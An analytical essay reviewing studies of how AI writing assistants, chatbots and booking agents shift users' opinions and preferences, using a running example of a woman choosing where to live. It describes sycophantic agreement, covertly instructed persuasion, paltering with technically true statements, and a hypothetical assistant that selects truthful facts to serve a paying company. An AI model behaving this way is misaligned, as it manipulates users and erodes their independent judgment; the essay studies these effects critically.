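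Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, and attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale, larger than the effect of showing people a static list. Dolan also reports that it appeared among people who accepted no suggestions. Warnings made no difference, whether they came before or after the task.

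Jakesch and colleagues proposed, among other explanations, that people infer their opinions from what they have just written. This can't fully explain the result for people who accepted no suggestions, since the assistant wrote none of their text. Attention is a better candidate. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people using such tools shift from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the AI's, a pattern it calls "reactive writing". Someone who rejects a suggestion has still spent a few seconds thinking about it, and has spent less time on their own ideas. If Ruth drafts a message to her sister about the move, and the software keeps proposing sentences about salaries, she may delete every one and still finish thinking about pay.

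### Leans without instructions

Most of the experiments so far used models instructed to push in one direction. For ordinary assistants, the more relevant question is whether their advice favors one side without such instructions. In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), Wynes, Shah and Milardović tested this with pairs of policy dilemmas that differed only in which option was already in place. One pair, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), concerns a rule that wind turbines must pause during bird migration, which reduces their emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the rule, but advised keeping it when asked whether to repeal it.

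The researchers collected 28,800 responses to such dilemmas from six chatbots. The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so switching chatbots would not have helped much. But advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear status quo bias.

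Favouring an existing policy can be reasonable, because repealing a rule has drawbacks and the fact that somebody adopted it is weak evidence in its favour. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) quotes Wynes making a similar concession about proven medical advice. But a gap of 36 points is large for dilemmas that state the same trade-off, and an official who relied on these chatbots would get different advice depending on whether she asked before or after the policy was adopted.

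Wynes and colleagues measured the advice itself, not its effect on people. In the chatbot experiments on budgets and job offers, people were more likely to choose an option when a chatbot described it as the status quo, which suggests that users may respond to the same cue. We also can't expect users' own judgment to cancel out the bias in the advice. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a nationally representative sample rated a town layout designed for walking and cycling lower when told it was planned than when told it already existed. Models may even have some of these biases more strongly than people do. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more than human participants did, and their answers changed with yes-or-no wording in a way that people's did not.

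Users can also set the frame without realising it. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on high-stakes scenarios worded as either gains or losses, with identical probabilities. All seven gave riskier advice when the scenarios were worded as losses, though by different amounts. The effect remained when the scenarios were rephrased conversationally, and it was larger than the variation from asking the same question several times. A patient who asks about her chance of dying may therefore get different advice from one who asks about her chance of surviving.

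Models also change material they are only supposed to pass on. UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?* describes a study in which six older models did this and affected customers' behaviour as a result.

Assistants can also reduce biases. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 British and American adults in four scenarios designed to trigger well-known biases, including anchoring and the reluctance to abandon a project after spending money on it. Some participants had no AI advice, some could click for it, some saw it automatically and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. Whether AI advice reduced a bias depended on the bias and on how the advice was designed. Reducing a bias is still influence compared with having no assistant, though probably a kind that most people would welcome. To counter status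 quo bias, Wynes suggests asking the chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

### Agents that book and buy

An AI agent, an assistant that carries out tasks such as booking and buying, can turn advice into a true default, because the user no longer has to act for the advice to take effect. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 23% of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025, though the person presumably still made the final choice in many of these purchases.

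Suppose Ruth has chosen the coastal city and tells an agent to reserve a flat there below a certain rent. Forty flats qualify. She hasn't mentioned the district, the length of the lease or whether she would rather be near the water or the station, so the agent has to decide these to book one. It might take the cheapest flat, the first on the list or the one most like what other tenants choose. Whichever it picks, Ruth gets that flat unless she cancels. She is in the same position as the Pennsylvania drivers, most of whom kept their default insurance.

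Order can matter much more in this setting than it did in the e-book experiment. When the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first, 73% of participants chose something else. An agent that bought the first book on the same list would have bought a sponsored one every time. The weak order effect depended on people looking through the options themselves.

A slant in an assistant's advice also matters more when the assistant acts for the user. The University of Waterloo reports that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users who said they lived in Norway than to those in Canada, but in both countries at a lower rate than people were already buying them. Users can ignore a recommendation, but if agents bought cars on the same basis, electric cars' share of sales would fall.

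A developer can have the agent ask the user before it pays. This helps if the user considers the alternatives, but showing one flat with a button to approve it still makes that flat the default, and showing three of forty flats still leaves out the rest. Asking about every detail would remove most of the agent's influence, but also most of the reason to use an agent. A sensible compromise is for the agent to ask about anything expensive or hard to reverse, such as a two-year lease, and settle the rest itself.

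At first the agent changes only what Ruth gets, but what she wants may change later. Research has found that people value an option more after choosing it, but the people studied had made the choice themselves, so the finding may not apply to a flat that software picked. Living there could still change what she wants, just as moving to the coast for lower rent could. If the flat is near the station and the agent learns her tastes from past bookings, it will also count the flat as evidence that she already wanted to live near the station.

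## Why agreeing with users and copying their views also changes them

An agent that books a flat for Ruth has to make choices she hasn't made herself. A developer might try to avoid this by building an assistant that only follows her lead, doing what she asks, sharing her opinions and taking her side. If the assistant adds nothing of its own, it would seem to leave her preferences unchanged.

An assistant can follow a user's lead in several ways. If Ruth asks for an email accepting a job on the coast and the assistant writes it, the assistant defers to a request. If she writes that the coast is obviously the best choice and it agrees and adds three more reasons, it mirrors an opinion. It can also mirror her tone by matching her excitement. If she feels guilty about living far from her sister and it replies that her guilt makes sense, it validates a feeling.

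An assistant can validate users while contradicting their opinions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts support. Writing Ruth's email isn't sycophantic, and neither is telling her that coastal rents are low when they are. Doing what she asks can still affect what she wants later, but most of the evidence is about AIs agreeing with people's opinions and approving of what they have done.

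### How agreement raises confidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence she sees. Suppose a person has some initial evidence d₀, which gives her a probability p(h | d₀) for each hypothesis h. She tells a chatbot her current guess, h\*. An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic one draws its example d₁ from p(d | h\*), meaning that it offers what she would expect to see if her guess were right. She takes this for independent evidence and updates on it. Averaged over the guesses people might start with and the examples they would then get, their beliefs end up where they began:

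E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

People as a group therefore get no closer to the truth, but each person becomes more confident in her own guess because she keeps seeing examples that fit it.

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance that she would be happier on the coast than inland, and tells an assistant she is leaning towards the coast. The assistant responds with three stories of people who moved there and loved it. If she thinks each happy story is twice as likely to turn up if the coast would suit her, her confidence should rise to 92% (odds of 3 to 2 become 24 to 2). But the assistant picked those stories because of what she said, and would have found three about the inland city if she had leaned that way, so they are not evidence of where she would be happier. Her preference for the coast rests partly on this belief, so it is now much firmer for no good reason.

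Batista and Griffiths tested the idea by asking 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". GPT-5.1 showed participants more sequences over three rounds, and the researchers varied how it chose those sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
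| --- | --- | --- |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People have little at stake in a number puzzle, so the size of the effect may not carry over to decisions about where to live. The mechanism probably does, since the assistant is selecting what to say based on the user's own opinion.

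Flattery seems to matter less than this selection of one-sided facts. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. One-sided facts drove this change, while validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that a warm, human-like tone had no detectable effect on how people judged a conflict. A developer who removed every compliment but left the one-sided reasons would therefore leave most of the influence in place.

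### Conflicts and apologies

Agreement can also remove the objections that would have made someone reconsider. In a preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with another person and discuss it with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

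In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where readers of an online forum had judged them in the wrong, then read a single reply. The differences were larger. When they wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one. Approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain part of the gap.

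All three experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much either changed people compared with using no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, built a neutral chatbot by using a second model to remove validating language from the first one's replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. Much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people more apologetic, though the two teams measured slightly different things.

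### Why people go back to assistants that agree

Participants in the live conversations rated the approving chatbot's answers as better and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Developers commonly train assistants on such ratings, so training can reward agreement. If people then take their problems to the assistant instead of to someone who might object, it influences more than any single opinion.

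In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters, many involving a questionable decision, such as ending a friendship. People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among people who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social contact, scoring 5.51 out of seven compared with 5.70.

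These effects are small, and satisfaction was only an exploratory measure. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and felt equally understood by them. But people with the sycophantic chatbot, unlike the other group, felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and this difference statistically accounted for a large part of the drop in satisfaction.

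A shorter experiment suggests how this could entrench a view. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then asked them about discussing it later with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through. If Ruth feels this way after an assistant has spent the evening agreeing with her about the coast, she may not phone her sister, who would have asked about jobs.

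### How much ordinary assistants agree

Chatbots have tended to agree with users for years. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (2024), Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues gave five early chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets. The chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. Cheng and colleagues later tested eleven models, since superseded, on 2,000 forum posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

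More recent assistants still tend to agree with users. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular chatbot on its default settings. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. People liked both better than the challenging chatbot, but said they learned more from the challenging one. Instructions can reduce the tendency to agree. Lee also reports a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree cut replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%.

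Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the best evidence on how an ordinary amount of agreement affects choices. They gave 1,500 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much to invest. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either immediately, after about three minutes with a chatbot set up to resemble a consumer product, or after talking to a version told to make them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary version was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Its sycophancy was about average compared with 54 other models from eight companies, and the comparison showed no clear trend over time.

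Choices by people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with such a chatbot than with no chatbot, about a fifth of the original gap. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to push people further in the direction they already leaned. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a lopsided answer contains points people had overlooked. Consistent with this, 38% of the considerations went against the user's leaning, and answers to questions with a correct solution became more accurate.

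The result should make us doubt that everyday sycophancy drives most people to extremes, at least within one short conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje and colleagues also found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, only from models with special instructions. But the result doesn't show that an agreeable assistant leaves people's preferences unchanged, because the ordinary chatbot changed what people chose.

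The more sycophantic version comes closer to doing so. It raised supporting considerations 77% of the time, and average choices in both groups were about the same as with no chatbot. However, it increased people's certainty that they had chosen correctly more than the ordinary version did.

### Whether keeping a view counts as influence

Someone could defend agreement as respect for autonomy. Ruth is an adult and the move is hers to make, so it isn't the assistant's place to argue her out of it. On this view, making her surer of what she already wants doesn't change what she wants.

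Whether that is right depends on what she would otherwise have done. Suppose that on Sunday, after a sunny weekend by the sea, Ruth tells the assistant she wants to live on the coast. Without the assistant, she would have phoned her sister, thought about her salary, and preferred the capital again by Friday. Instead, the assistant agrees with her, and on Friday she still prefers the coast. Her ranking hasn't changed since Sunday, but the assistant has influenced it by sustaining a wish that would otherwise have passed.

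The defence succeeds with a different baseline. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Leung and Urminsky, who found that people often search online with terms that reflect what they already believe, and so get results that support it. If Ruth would otherwise have searched for "benefits of living by the sea", or had made up her mind years ago, an agreeable assistant may have changed little. Agreement should matter most for people whose wishes are recent or weak, because they are the most likely to have reconsidered without it.

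Respect for users' autonomy is also a much better reason to do what they ask than to mirror their opinions. The assistant can write Ruth's acceptance email without telling her that the coast is the right choice. If she asks what it thinks, she probably wants an independent view, and agreement passed off as one makes it harder for her to decide well. People don't reliably notice the difference. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" about as often as they did the disapproving one.

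People sometimes want agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. If Ruth wants comfort after a bad day and knows that is what she is getting, arguing with her seems presumptuous. But in the experiment on economic decisions, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

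### Disagreeing on principle

An assistant that always disagreed with users would be no more neutral than one that always agreed, because it would also influence their views. Rathje and colleagues found that disagreeable chatbots made attitudes less extreme and less certain, which is harmful when the user was right to be sure. Participants saw these chatbots as highly biased but saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased.

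A contrarian assistant also lets the user's opinion determine what it says, since it argues the opposite. In the number puzzle, only half as many people found the rule with the chatbot designed to disprove their guesses as with the random list. One reason may be that a counterexample to one guess can suggest another wrong one. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "goes up in equal steps". Random sequences didn't depend on the guess, so they showed people more of what the rule allowed.

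A better aim is for the assistant to raise the same considerations whichever way the user leans. Developers can test this by sending two messages that differ only in the stated leaning and comparing the answers. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the user's leaning than when it opposed it. This figure would be negative for a contrarian assistant and zero for an independent one. But an assistant could score zero while always mentioning the capital's salaries and never its rents. Even a balanced set of accurate facts would probably include some that were new to Ruth, and those might change her mind.

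## Whether preference change caused by accurate information is harmless

A developer might accept that facts will change Ruth's mind and argue that this is harmless, because if an assistant tells only the truth, any resulting change in what people want is an improvement they make themselves. When Ruth learns that inland employers pay better than she thought and moves the inland city to the top of her list, she has corrected a mistake and probably wouldn't want to return to it.

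A preference derived from beliefs is only as good as those beliefs, so correcting them usually improves the preference by the person's own standards. A ban on falsehoods might also limit how far an assistant can push people, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. But it is much harder to defend the claim that accuracy is enough to make preference change harmless, regardless of which truths the assistant picks and how they affect the person.

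### Why free information ought to help

The best support for the truth-only defence is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why we should learn more about a horse before betting on it, if a probability based on less evidence is still correct relative to that evidence. Good proved that an ideal reasoner never lowers the expected utility of her choice (the average value to her of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is) by looking at free evidence first. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a close forerunner in 1931.

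Suppose Ruth has narrowed her choice to the coast and the inland city. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the coast would suit her better, and she values the right choice at 1 and the wrong one at 0. If she decides now, she picks the inland city and her expected utility is 0.7. Now suppose that a friend who knows both places, and is right about such things 80% of the time, first gives her an opinion. If the friend favours the coast, Ruth's probability for the coast rises to 63% and she goes there. Otherwise she goes inland. Her chance of being right, and so her expected utility, is now 0.24 + 0.56 = 0.8. If the friend were right only 60% of the time, she would go inland whatever the friend said, and her expected utility would still be 0.7.

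In general, let the hypotheses be Hᵢ, the possible observations Eₖ and the available acts Aⱼ, and let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act Aⱼ if Hᵢ is true. Good's result is that

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

On the left, she looks first and picks the best act for each observation. On the right, she picks one act for all of them. She can't do worse by looking first, because she could always pick the same act whatever she saw.

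The proof relies on several conditions. Getting the evidence must not use up money, time or anything else she cares about, and looking at it must not affect how her options turn out. She must know what her options are. Her basic preferences must stay fixed, since the same utilities appear on both sides of the formula, and she must update her beliefs by Bayes's rule. Even then, the result holds only on average. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that a particular tip may still mislead.

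Ahmed and Salow also argue that the theorem can fail for a careful reasoner who doesn't know exactly what evidence she has. They imagine someone glancing at an unmarked clock whose hand has sixty possible positions, which she can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, and loses. When the number is even, she bets on odd and loses again, so she would do better not to look. *The Value of Biased Information* (Das, 2023) describes related cases in which someone can know beforehand that an inquiry will raise her confidence in a claim, whether or not it is true. These examples depend on disputed views about what evidence is, and they would be a poor reason to distrust an assistant's answer about rents.

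Good's theorem compares having some evidence with having none. It doesn't address who chose the evidence or what other evidence the person might have had. These limits apply generally, but they matter more for assistants.

### Truths that someone else has chosen

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much this choice can matter. A prosecutor wants convictions, whether or not defendants are guilty. The judge wants correct verdicts and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3, so without further evidence the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor decides which investigation to run, such as which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full result truthfully.

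Out of 100 defendants, the test that is best for the prosecutor implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A defendant it implicates is therefore guilty with probability 30/60 = 0.5, which is just enough to convict.

| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 70 |
| Fully informative | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 100 |
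| The prosecutor's design | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 70 |

The judge knows how the test works and that the prosecutor designed it to get convictions, yet it still gains the prosecutor 60 convictions per 100 cases. Good's theorem holds, since the judge is right 70% of the time with or without the test, but she gains nothing from the evidence.

An assistant could do the same. Suppose a property company pays the assistant's developer for every user who moves to the coast, and 100 users start where Ruth does, with a 30% chance that the coast would suit them better. The assistant can ask either whether they like the coast in summer or whether they like it in winter. The 30 who would be happier there like it in both seasons, another 30 like it only in summer, and the remaining 40 like it in neither. The assistant asks about summer and truthfully tells the 60 who say yes that half of the people who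 give this answer are better off on the coast. If users move whenever the odds are at least even, all 60 move, and 30 of them would have been better off inland. Every statement was true and the assistant hid no result, so a developer that checked only for accuracy would find nothing wrong.

Real assistants don't have such precise control over what users learn. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that 60% is the highest conviction rate the prosecutor could get from a judge who reasons correctly, whatever form the communication took. There is some evidence that language models can learn this kind of strategy. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), models tried to shift another model's opinions by choosing what to reveal. Stronger models shifted them further, and training made even a small model much better at it. Because the audience was a model, the experiment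 can't show how far people would move. The only human participants were 45 people who judged whether the receiving model's changes of mind were reasonable.

Users are often in a worse position than the judge, because they don't know that anyone selected the facts. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* uses the example of a coin that lands either heads two-thirds of the time or tails two-thirds of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. A listener who initially thought both biases equally likely, and who assumes the three flips were picked at random, should now be 89% confident that the coin favours heads. If she knows that the speaker reports every head and no tails, she can work out that the other seven flips were tails, and her confidence should fall to 6%.

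People respond to misleading truths, though less than to lies. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with GPT-4o, which argued for or against it (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false. When the model was free to lie, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 11.9 points out of 100. In a separate experiment, when the model was told to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points.

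Part of this drop came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because the facts it presented led it to argue against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. About 6% of its claims were still false, down from 23%, so falsehoods may explain some of the remaining effect. Costello and colleagues attribute much of it to paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. The accuracy rule did not noticeably weaken arguments against the theories, so it favoured true conclusions over false ones. The truth-only defence is therefore partly right, but the model still moved people towards false conclusions under the rule.

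Paltering, which means misleading people with technically true statements, may become more common if developers prevent outright lies. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), paltering was associated with successful persuasion. But the persuaders were free to lie, and they paltered without also making false statements in only 1.4% of 3,563 conversations.

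### Changes that are not corrections

In Good's theorem, information is evidence about known options that a person values on a fixed scale. Accurate statements can also change the options or the scale.

For example, learning that the university town she had never considered exists doesn't tell Ruth which of her hypotheses about the three cities is true. Adding the town to her list can't make her best option worse, but the assistant may have picked it from dozens of towns. A new option can also change how someone chooses among the old ones, as with the dinner guest who would take the last apple only if there were also an orange.

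Vivid detail is harder to judge. Suppose Ruth already knows that commuting in the capital takes fifty minutes, and the assistant accurately describes standing on a packed train in January with someone's wet umbrella against her leg. The capital may then drop in her ranking. The description may have corrected her idea of what the commute would be like. But if the assistant describes the coast's drawbacks only in numbers, it has made the capital's faults easier to imagine than the coast's, and her new ranking may reflect that difference in style.

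Accurate information can spoil the thing it describes. A reader who learns how a detective novel ends may no longer want to read it, even though she had no false beliefs about the book. Wheeler recounts a standard defence of Good's principle, that learning has a hidden downside in apparent exceptions like this one, and the principle covers only information without such a downside. This defence saves the principle but doesn't help the assistant much, because the reader can't weigh the downside herself before she hears the ending. The assistant has to decide whether she would want to know.

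Finally, the order in which people learn facts can affect the preferences they end up with. An ideal reasoner who learns two facts ends up with the same beliefs whichever comes first, but the framing and order experiments showed that people often don't. The problem is greater for experiences than for facts. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream would cleanse the palate between flavours and vary their order. If Ruth spends a week on the coast and then a week in the capital, the capital may seem noisier than if she had gone there first, and there is no obvious way to remove the effect of the first week.

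### What a fully informed person would want

A defender could reply that even these changes are improvements if they bring Ruth's preferences closer to those she would have with full information. Several philosophers, including Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, have defined a person's good in roughly this way. On their full-information accounts, something is good for Ruth if she would want it once she fully understood her options, including what it would be like to live with each. In Railton's version, what is good for Ruth is what the fully informed Ruth would want the actual Ruth to want. The difference matters because a fully informed Ruth would have no use for a guidebook to the three cities, but she would want the actual Ruth to read one.

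The philosopher David Enoch objects that these accounts can't explain why informed desires should count for more. We change the battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show, but if desires themselves make things good, no independent standard makes better-informed desires more accurate. Sobel replies that a desire formed in ignorance is, in a sense, not for the thing as it really is. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and the marriage she wants is not one they could have. This is the best support I have found for extending the truth-only defence to basic preferences, because it explains how knowledge could improve even a desire for something in itself.

 

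An assistant, however, provides far less than full information. Someone who hears about three heads out of ten flips has more true information than someone who hears nothing, but may be further from the truth. Similarly, an accurate answer can move Ruth away from what she would want if she knew everything.

It is also doubtful that anyone could be fully informed. In 1994 Sobel argued that some experiences rule out others. Someone who has already had many first kisses can't experience the next as a person who has never kissed anyone would. *Against utilitarianism*, which reconstructs his argument, distinguishes two ways an ideal judge might sample every possible life. She could remember each life as she lived the next, but then the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. Or she could forget each life before starting the next, but then her verdicts at different points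 might conflict, and we would need some way to decide between them.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that how well people can appreciate a life depends on their own character, so no one could appreciate every life. She also doubted that someone changed by so much learning would have the authority to judge what was good for the person they were before. Two years on the coast might teach Ruth what living there is like, but also change her so that she can no longer see the appeal of the capital.

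One reply in *Against utilitarianism* is that these objections require a judge who never makes mistakes, a standard that no method of judging lives could meet. Sobel himself wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible available, though he did not claim to have answered every objection. An approximate version may be good enough for comparing three cities, but it gives a developer no practical way to check whether a given answer has moved a user's preferences in the right direction.

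### When such a change is benign

A more workable test looks at how the change came about. A preference change that follows accurate information is probably benign if it meets four conditions:

1. The information is relevant to something the person cares about.
2. The selection is representative, meaning that it supports roughly the conclusion that the wider body of facts would.
3. The person can check the information and look for what is missing.
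4. She would endorse the change later, knowing how it happened.

The corrected figure for inland pay should meet all four. The question about summers on the coast fails the second, because half of the people who moved would have stayed away if they had also been asked about winters.

It is hard to judge which facts are relevant when people care about things they would rather not care about. Suppose a man asks about the inland city, and the assistant mentions how many recent immigrants live there. This puts him off, and he is ashamed of his reaction. The fact is relevant to a preference he has but not to the preferences he wants to have. It seems right for the assistant not to volunteer it, but if he asks directly, refusing would be hard to justify.

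A representative selection can also leave out what matters most. Five facts that reflect most patients' experience of a drug would omit a one in 10,000 risk of death, which many patients would want to know about. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) shows that, for some kinds of data, deliberately lopsided evidence can be more informative than a random sample when the person evaluating it expects the selection. If Ruth asks for the worst that residents say about each city, she may learn more from the complaints than from a random sample of comments, and she won't mistake them for typical opinions because she asked for complaints.

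Few users can check everything an assistant tells them. Ruth can look up rents, but she can't verify a complex climate model's flood forecast for the coastal city. Applied strictly, the third condition would count against telling her about the forecast, even though she badly needs to know it before buying a flat. A more reasonable requirement is that independent experts can check the forecast and that she can find out what they concluded. But checking facts one at a time doesn't reveal a slanted selection. Costello and colleagues warn that fact-checkers can't flag claims that are technically accurate, so someone also has to look for what the answer left out.

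Later endorsement can mislead in both directions. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, some people were content with a book until they learned it was sponsored. The condition therefore requires endorsement from people who know how they were influenced.

Someone may also reject a change that meets the other three conditions. A woman learns from an accurate test result that she carries a gene for an incurable disease, drops her plan to train as a surgeon, and wishes for the rest of her life that she had never found out. Another woman with the same result is grateful for the warning. An assistant that has read the result can't tell in advance how a user will react. It can ask whether she wants to know, but if it asks only when the news is bad, she can infer the result from being asked.

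## Neutral aims and neutral effects

A developer that can't predict how a true answer will affect someone might admit that its assistant influences what people want, and promise only that nobody is trying to make them want one thing rather than another. Liberal philosophers weakened their claim in much the same way when they argued about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life.

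### Neutrality in political philosophy

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls held that a state should do nothing intended to favour one "comprehensive doctrine", such as a religion or a philosophy of life, over another. This is neutrality of aim. He gave up on neutrality of effect, because any set of laws influences which doctrines gain followers over time. If the law lets people leave their church, some churches will shrink, even if the legislators did not intend it.

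Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, defended liberals against critics who thought the liberal state was biased towards individualistic ways of life. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, draws on Kymlicka to show that even uncontroversial liberal policies have unequal effects. Basic freedoms make it harder for boring ways of life to keep their followers, and a fair distribution of wealth makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals don't think the state owes either group compensation, so Patten concludes that they recognise no general duty to be neutral in effect.

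Patten also separates aim from justification. A government breaches neutrality of aim if it tries to make some way of life more or less successful. It breaches neutrality of justification if its basic reason for a policy is a judgment about how good some way of life is. The two breaches usually occur together, but a government could commit only the first by promoting a religion purely to win votes. It could commit only the second by refusing to repair chapels because it thinks religion worthless, without caring whether religion declines.

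Joseph Raz, the best-known critic of neutrality, devotes a section of *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to why strict political neutrality is impossible. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) recounts his distinction between two versions of neutrality. The first requires a state to be neutral about each person's chance of living by the ideals they already have. The second, more demanding version also requires it to be neutral about how likely people are to adopt one ideal rather than another. The argument that assistants can't avoid influencing preferences mainly threatens the second version. An assistant could help Ruth equally well with a move to any of the three cities and still make one of them more appealing to her.

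The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski considers the less demanding version realistic. Iwasa replies that even this version is almost impossible, partly because a state must divide limited goods and services among people who want different things. That objection is weaker for an assistant, since writing a good letter to a landlord on the coast doesn't reduce the help it can give someone moving inland. But space and attention are still limited within a single answer.

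### What would count as a breach

Patten proposes a further sense, neutrality of treatment, which concerns how much a policy helps or hinders each way of life. If a state taxes the goods needed for one way of life at 15% and the goods needed for another at 25%, it treats the two ways of life unequally, even if nobody changes how they live. A town that opens a field to any team treats softball and cricket players equally, even if there are too few cricketers for a game.

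Suppose Ruth has moved to a coastal city that is about to vote on capping rents, and she asks an assistant whether to vote for the cap. The table shows one way the assistant could breach neutrality in each sense.

| Sense of neutrality | Example of a breach |
| --- | --- |
| Aim | Landlords pay the developer to reduce support for the cap, and it trains the assistant to do so |
| Justification | The developer has the assistant leave out arguments against the cap because it thinks a settled life is better than a mobile one |
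| Treatment | The assistant will write a leaflet for the cap but not one against it |
| Effect | People who ask about the cap end up more inclined to support it than they would have been under the baseline |

The landlords' deal need not breach neutrality of justification, because the developer's reason is money and not a view about how people should live.

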